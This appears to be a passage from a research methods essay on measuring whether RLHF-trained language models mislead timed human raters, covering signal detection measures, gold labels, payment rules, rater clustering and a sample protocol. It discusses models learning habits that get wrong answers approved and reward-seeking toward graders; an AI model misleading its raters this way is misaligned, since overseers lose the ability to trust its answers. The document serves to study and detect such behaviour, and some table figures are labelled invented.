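The comparison between copies would miss a model that misleads every reader in the same way. Suppose RLHF has taught a model to add quotations to all its answers, whether or not the quotations settle the question. Both copies would do this, and raters might accept 65% of the wrong answers from each. The difference would be zero, although the model learned the habit because raters approved of it. Højmark and colleagues exclude such cases from their definition of reward-seeking. They mention a game-playing agent that circled endlessly to collect points instead of finishing a boat race, and point out that a system can score well without representing its grader.

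The restatements could still reveal how much a habit like this misleads raters. To find out whether RLHF caused the habit, researchers would have to prepare restatements for the model before and after RLHF. If presentation added 3 percentage points to the false positive rate before RLHF and 15 afterwards, and the questions and raters were comparable, hard questions and careless raters would be a poor explanation for the increase.

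A difference between the two copies would show that expectations about the judge affected the output, but it would not establish an intent to deceive. The copy that expected a hurried rater might have adopted the brisk, confident style people often use for busy readers. More errors on questions the model could answer would make this explanation less likely but would not rule it out, because a brisk style may also come with less careful reading of the passage.

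The result would apply to the two trained copies, and the original model might behave differently. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that their training could have had side effects beyond the intended beliefs, and they did not broadly compare the models before and after it. A developer also could not use either part of the test to estimate how often the model gives misleading answers in everyday use. That would require a sample of real requests for which someone can establish the right answers.

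## What a test with timed raters must control

Comparing models with human raters means counting which answers the raters accept. In Wen's reading task, for example, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65%. To interpret that rise, we also need to know how the share of right answers they accepted changed.

### Discrimination and threshold

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates a rater's discrimination between right and wrong answers from their threshold for accepting an answer. Each answer gives the rater an impression of being right, and the rater accepts it if that impression is strong enough. Discrimination, or d′, is the distance between the average strength of this impression for right answers and for wrong ones, in standard deviations. The threshold, or c, is the strength the rater requires, measured from the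 midpoint between those averages.

If H is the share of right answers that raters accept and F the share of wrong ones, the usual formulas, as given in *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), are

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z turns a share into a number of standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Both formulas assume that raters' impressions of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with the same spread. A d′ of 0 means raters can't tell right answers from wrong ones, and a negative c means they accept answers readily.

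In the table, the 41% and 65% are Wen's figures, rounded, while the 70% and 87% are invented.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 41% | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| After training, if acceptance of right answers rises too | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| After training, if it stays the same | 70% | 65% | 0.14 | −0.45 |

If acceptance of right answers rises to 87%, raters distinguish right from wrong as well as they did before but accept more of both. A developer could restore the old rates by telling them to be stricter. If acceptance of right answers stays at 70%, strictness won't help much, because raters would have to accept only about 46% of right answers to bring acceptance of wrong ones back down to 41%.

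The threshold c is easy to misread because it depends on the answers as well as the rater. In the last row, c changes even though raters accept as many right answers as before, because more convincing wrong answers have moved the midpoint. The formulas also can't distinguish a rater who has become more lenient from a model whose answers have all become more convincing by the same amount. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by having each rater judge both models' answers in a random order, without knowing which model wrote which. Any difference in c between the models must then come from the answers.

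Wen's results look more like the last row than the middle one, because the extra approvals went almost entirely to wrong answers. With the task-specific reward, d′ became negative.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (*Beyond AI advice*, 2026) applied the same formulas to ten datasets of people receiving AI advice. When the advice contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted it 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. Raters who see the model's answer before forming their own view may be much less reluctant, so a test should fix the order in which raters see the question, the source material and the answer.

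### Gold labels and matched questions

Gold labels must not come from people who work under the same conditions as the raters. Suppose researchers used the majority verdict of three timed raters as the gold label, and each rater accepted 60% of wrong answers. If the three judged independently, their majority would accept 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 ≈ 65% of wrong answers, which would then be labeled correct. The most convincing errors would be left out of the error count, and the model would seem more accurate and less misleading than it was.

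This problem didn't affect the reading questions in Wen's study because three to five people without a time limit had settled each answer. Labellers also shouldn't see the model's argument, because it might persuade them too. And they need enough evidence to decide, which the panel in *GAUGE* lacked because it couldn't see the database.

Even a few labelling mistakes can account for a noticeable share of the wrong answers that raters appear to accept. Suppose 5% of the answers labelled wrong are actually right, and raters accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The measured false positive rate is then 0.95 × 40% + 0.05 × 80% = 42%, only two points above the true rate, but about one in ten of the accepted answers labelled wrong is actually right. Researchers should have an independent expert re-check a sample of these accepted answers.

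Comparing models only on questions that both get wrong keeps differences in question difficulty from being mistaken for differences in persuasiveness, but the result then covers only some of each model's errors. Suppose an older model misses 40 of 100 questions, a newer one misses 10, and 8 questions are missed by both. The comparison then uses only those 8 unusually hard questions and leaves out the 32 that the newer model corrected. Readers therefore also need to know how many wrong answers raters accept per 100 ordinary answers from each model, which requires raters to judge some questions that only one model got wrong.

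Kirchner and colleagues similarly dropped every problem for which a model's 128 attempts were all right or all wrong, about a third of the problems in each round. Their results don't show how people judge solutions to problems that the model always fails.

Matching is also harder with strong models because they make fewer errors. To find 400 questions that two models both miss, researchers need 1,600 questions if the models miss the same quarter of them, but 20,000 if they miss the same one in fifty. They could use a harder task instead, but reliable gold labels for it may be more difficult to obtain.

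### What raters expect and what they see

A rater who has seen nine right answers in a row will probably be less suspicious of the tenth. If researchers showed each model's ordinary output in a separate block, the more accurate model could have a higher false positive rate just because its raters had relaxed. To prevent this, they can mix the two models' answers, make half of each model's answers wrong and tell raters the proportion.

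What raters hear about the proportion of wrong answers is likely to affect their threshold. In *Represented but misread* (2026), the researchers asked language models whether texts came from an AI or a person, and told them that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts came from an AI. They chose this manipulation because it should change the threshold but not discrimination. A similar check with people would show whether the two measures are separate in this task. In *Confirmation bias*, participants heard that the model was correct most of the time, which is closer to what chatbot users assume. Raters who expect half of the answers to be wrong may be warier than those users, so the test's false positive rate could be lower than in everyday use.

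Raters shouldn't find out after each verdict whether they were right, because they could learn to spot one model's typical mistakes. Early items may also have a lasting effect. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, made sure the AI's first two recommendations were the best available, because earlier research had found that initial mistakes can make people distrust an AI. When two models are compared, showing each rater the items in a separate random order spreads such effects evenly across both.

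Length is harder to control. A longer argument leaves less time to check the passage, so a wordy model can look more misleading than a concise one even if its individual claims are no more convincing. Longer reasoning might also make a reader suspicious. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that, for AI overseers, extra steps could hide errors and lower discrimination, or raise doubts and lead the overseer to reject sound work. It counts rejecting an error as a "hit", so its c has the opposite meaning from the one used here. Studies should report both acceptance rates to avoid this confusion.

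Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied the persuasiveness of explanations while keeping their length roughly constant. They asked 320 people to predict outcomes such as whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. The researchers used only cases in which the prediction was the same for all three kinds of explanation, and the explanations had similar average lengths and reading levels. Explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong, but did not significantly change their accuracy.

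Holding length constant can remove part of what researchers want to measure, because a model may have learned to mislead by writing more. Marusich and colleagues cite evidence that limiting length can make a text less persuasive. The main comparison should therefore use each model's answers at their natural length, in the same font and layout. A secondary analysis can compare answers of similar length to see how much of the difference between models remains.

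Finally, the model must receive the full source material, which the model in Wen's reading task did not, and raters must be able to open that material too. Researchers can log the exact text given to the model to check that it received the full source.

### Choosing and preparing raters

Raters who perform at chance on the earlier model can already barely tell correct answers from incorrect ones, so a more misleading model could appear harmless when tested on them. Experts who catch every error would also hide the difference. The choice of population also matters. In the manipulation study by Akbulut and colleagues, 22 of 24 comparisons between participants in India and those in the UK or the US showed significant differences in how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. A test should recruit the kind of people it is meant to describe and measure their skill on separate questions.

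Wen's group used ten practice items, which is too few to screen raters precisely by score. Someone tossing a coin would get at least six right 38% of the time, and a rater who is normally right 60% of the time would get four or fewer right 17% of the time. Wen's group also read raters' written reasons, which helps. Screening on the test itself is riskier. Kirchner's group removed four people who did no better than chance, but a conscientious rater misled by the model may score just as low. It is safer to set a cut-off for the practice items in advance, let everyone finish the test, and publish the results with and without the raters who fell below it.

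Practice can change raters' threshold as well as their discrimination. If nearly all the practice answers are wrong, raters may simply learn to reject answers. The training in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) raised a similar concern because it showed analysts 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. After training, the analysts' d′ for telling the two apart had risen by 0.36, while their threshold had moved by 0.12, which was not statistically significant, so they had learned more than to call everything AI-generated. Giving raters equal numbers of right and wrong practice answers reduces this concern.

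Tools can affect the outcome in either direction. Kirchner's raters could not use calculators, scratch paper, ChatGPT or the internet, while Wen's programming raters could run code. Internet access doesn't necessarily prevent errors, since participants in one of the studies in *Confirmation bias* became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Raters should have the same tools for both models' answers, and the software should log tool use, because a rater who secretly asks a chatbot is no longer giving a human verdict.

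Fatigue would make a model look more misleading if most of its answers came late in a session. Randomizing the order of answers prevents this bias, and limiting working time reduces fatigue. Kirchner's group allowed each person at most four hours.

### Paying for honest confidence

Wen's programming raters could earn more on average by claiming to be certain than by reporting their real confidence. A proper scoring rule is a payment scheme that removes this incentive. Under the quadratic rule, a rater states a probability p that the answer is right. Let y be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. With a maximum of $3, the rater receives

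$3 × [1 − (y − p)²].

If the rater really believes that the probability is q, the expected payment is

$3 × [1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²].

The rater's report affects only the last term of the expected payment, which deducts nothing when raters report their actual confidence. A rater who is 60% sure expects to earn $2.28 by reporting 60% and $1.80 by reporting 100%.

The rule pays raters well even if they check nothing. A rater who skips the passage and reports 50% every time gets $2.25 per answer. Careful checking that makes the rater 90% sure raises the expected payment to $2.73, only 48 cents more for up to three minutes' work. Wen's simpler reading scheme would have paid 60 cents more for the same improvement. Researchers can strengthen the incentive to check by raising the maximum payment and lowering the fixed hourly pay. Raters who dislike risk may also report probabilities closer to 50%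 than they believe.

When raters state probabilities, researchers also don't have to decide in advance what counts as acceptance. They can calculate an AUROC for how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Under the assumptions behind d′, a d′ of 0.75 corresponds to an AUROC of about 70%, and 0.14 to about 54%.

A yes-or-no rate is still useful because developers train on yes-or-no verdicts. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) left "not sure" answers out of its signal-detection analysis, whereas Wen's group counted them as rejections. These two methods can give different false positive rates for the same verdicts, so a test should report the share of unsure verdicts separately.

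### Time as a varied condition

A single time limit can't show whether an error is convincing or just slow to check. Raters should therefore work under several limits, such as one, three and ten minutes and no limit. The figures in this table are invented:

| Time allowed | Wrong answers accepted, earlier model | Wrong answers accepted, trained model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 52% | 64% | 12 points |
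| 3 minutes | 42% | 60% | 18 points |
| 10 minutes | 25% | 48% | 23 points |
| No limit | 12% | 20% | 8 points |

With one minute, raters can check little of either model's output. With ten, they catch many of the earlier model's errors but fewer of the trained model's, and with no limit they catch most of both. A study with only one limit could report a gap of anywhere from 8 to 23 points for the same two models. The curve also shows that raters accept 42% of the earlier model's wrong answers after three minutes, but need more than ten minutes before they accept as few of the trained model's.

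Most experiments on whether time pressure increases reliance on AI study people who take advice from an AI while solving a problem themselves, which is similar to rating but not the same. According to *Offloading Score* (2026), there is robust evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on external tools. In a pathology experiment reported in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), average reliance on AI advice, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it. However, Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which reliance could rise or fall depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

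Two experiments on AI-assisted decisions show why each rater should work under only one time limit. Participants chose medicines for imaginary aliens by following a set of logical rules, and the timer showed a suggested limit of one minute per alien. In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. Those who saw the AI's recommendation straight away followed its wrong or second-best recommendations 51% of the time without the timer and 56% with it, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.13). However, people who had worked with the timer behaved much the same way after it was removed. In the second experiment, 316 people worked either entirely with the timer or entirely without it, and overreliance on immediate recommendations was significantly higher with the timer (p = 0.008).

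The software should also record how long raters take, since some may finish early. The people who judge without a time limit must not be the ones who set the gold labels, because the test would then check their judgments against their own labels.

### Verdicts that come in clusters

A thousand verdicts from ten people contain less information than one verdict each from a thousand people, because some raters are more lenient than others. If researchers ignore this, a chance difference between small groups of raters can look like a reliable difference between models. Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliance is fairly stable. People who relied too much on the AI in the first ten minutes tended to do so again in the next ten.

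The design effect measures the loss of information:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of verdicts per rater and ρ is the correlation between verdicts from the same rater. Suppose ten raters each judge 100 wrong answers from one model, and ρ is 0.05. If they accept about 40% of the answers overall, their individual acceptance rates typically differ from the average by about 11 percentage points. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, so the 1,000 verdicts give about as much precision as 168 independent ones.

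Much of this loss disappears when every rater judges both models, because a lenient rater then raises both rates. Let ρ′ be the correlation between one rater's verdicts on different models. For the difference between the models, the design effect becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ′.

If ρ′ is 0.04, this is 5.95 − 4 = 1.95. With 1,000 verdicts per model, the margin of error on the difference between the models is about 6 points when the same ten raters judge both. If a separate group of ten judged each model, the margin would be 10.5 points, even though the test would use twice as many people. The remaining uncertainty comes from raters whom one model misleads more than the other does.

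Each rater should judge both models but, as in Wen's study, never see the same question twice. To do this, researchers can divide the questions in half. One group of raters judges the earlier model's answers to the first half and the trained model's answers to the second, and the other group does the reverse. The study of intelligence analysts did something similar so that differences in difficulty between its two sets of images would cancel out.

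Verdicts also cluster by question. If five people judge each of 200 wrong answers and their verdicts on the same answer have a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and the 1,000 verdicts give about as much information as 455 independent ones. Having one person judge each of 1,000 answers is usually better. Some answers still need several raters so that researchers can measure how much people agree.

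A bootstrap can account for clustering by both rater and question. Researchers repeatedly draw whole raters and whole questions at random from their data, recalculate the result each time and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. The interval can be very wide. In *GAUGE*, the main judge preferred the worse of two similar agents 31% of the time, with an interval from 11.6% to 50.0% when Bodhwani and colleagues resampled whole families of agents built on the same model.

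Calculating d′ for individual raters requires a small correction, because a rater who accepts all ten right answers has an H of 100%, for which z is infinite. The usual correction, also used in the study of AI and human teammates, is to add 0.5 to the number accepted and 1 to the total, which gives 10.5/11, or about 95%.

### Drift between rounds

When researchers test a new model six months after an earlier one, the raters may have gained experience, or new people may have replaced them. Kirchner's month-long pilot had the same weakness.

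Anchor items, which are answers with known labels that appear in every round, reveal changes in how raters judge between rounds. Suppose raters accept 42% of the old model's wrong answers in the first round and 55% of the new model's in the second. If their acceptance of the wrong anchors also rose, from 40% to 50%, a change in the raters may account for 10 points of the 13-point increase.

Anchors are better at detecting large drifts than small ones. With 225 verdicts on wrong anchors in each round, the margin of error on the change is about nine percentage points. For a precise comparison, raters should judge the old model's answers again alongside the new model's. Returning raters shouldn't receive anchors they have already seen, and researchers should keep the anchors private so that new raters don't see them in advance.

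### Preregistration, consent and debriefing

A test with two models, four time limits and several measures involves many comparisons, and some may appear significant by chance. Eight independent comparisons at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸). To avoid this, researchers can publish a plan before collecting any verdicts that names one main comparison and fixes the sample size and the rules for excluding raters.

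Marusich's group preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would make people less accurate, and the data did not support it. A later, unplanned analysis suggested that those explanations might have made people worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The researchers labelled that analysis exploratory, so readers know it needs to be followed up in another study. Wen and colleagues mention in a footnote that they focused on a different set of questions earlier in their human study and later reweighted the results. They may have had good reasons, but a published plan would have let readers see what changed.

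Raters can give informed consent without knowing which model wrote an answer or what difference the researchers expect, which would spoil the test. They do need to know that an AI wrote the answers, that about half are wrong, how long they will have and how the payment works. Raters who fail the practice items should still be paid for their time, as those in Swaroop's experiments were.

Akbulut's group had to deceive participants, for instance by inviting them to donate to organisations that did not exist. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics oversaw the study, and participants afterwards received an explanation by video and text and had to pass a quiz on it. A test of wrong answers about stories or programs needs no such deception, but researchers should still tell raters which answers were wrong. This is essential if the answers concern medicine, law or anything else that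 people might act on. Researchers should wait until the round is over to tell them, so that raters can't pass the answers on.

### A protocol

This plan compares two models on questions about long passages, mainly to detect a difference of about ten percentage points between their false positive rates when raters have three minutes.

1. **Plan:** Publish the main comparison, the exclusion rules and the analysis, and obtain ethics approval.
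2. **Answers:** Give both models the full passages and log what they receive. Collect one answer per question from each, in the same format.
3. **Labels:** Have at least three people settle each question without a time limit and without seeing the models' arguments.
4. **Questions:** Select 400 that both models get wrong, 400 that both get right and 100 that only one gets right. This gives 1,800 answers, half of them wrong.
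5. **Raters:** Recruit 135 people and give them balanced practice items. Tell them that about half of the answers are wrong, and pay them under the quadratic rule.
6. **Three-minute group:** Have 45 raters judge 40 answers each, plus ten anchors, of which five are wrong.
7. **Other time limits:** Have 20 raters work with one minute, 20 with ten minutes and 50 with no limit. Each group judges the same 400 answers, 100 wrong and 100 right from each model.
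8. **Assignment:** Show every rater both models' answers in random order, without the models' names, and never the same question twice. Stop after four hours.
9. **Analysis:** Calculate margins of error by resampling whole raters and whole questions.
10. **Debriefing:** Send raters the correct answers when the round is over.

If judging an answer without a time limit takes 25 minutes, the plan needs about 350 rater-hours, nearly half of them for raters with no time limit. Each rater with a three-minute limit sees only about ten matched wrong answers from each model, so clustering by rater reduces precision only slightly. The margin of error on the main difference would be about 7 percentage points for the false positive rate and 0.25 for d′. At the other time limits, the margin for the false positive rate would be about 14 percentage points, which is enough to show the general shape of the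 curve.

| Numbers to publish | Broken down by |
|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted, right answers accepted and unsure verdicts | Model and time limit |
| d′, c and AUROC, with margins of error | Model and time limit |
| Accepted errors per 100 ordinary answers | Model |
| Average answer length and time raters spent | Model and time limit |
| Main result with and without raters below the practice cut-off | Model |
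| Correlation between verdicts by the same rater and on the same question | Time limit |
| Gold labels that a second expert overturned | Model |
| Right and wrong anchors accepted | Round |
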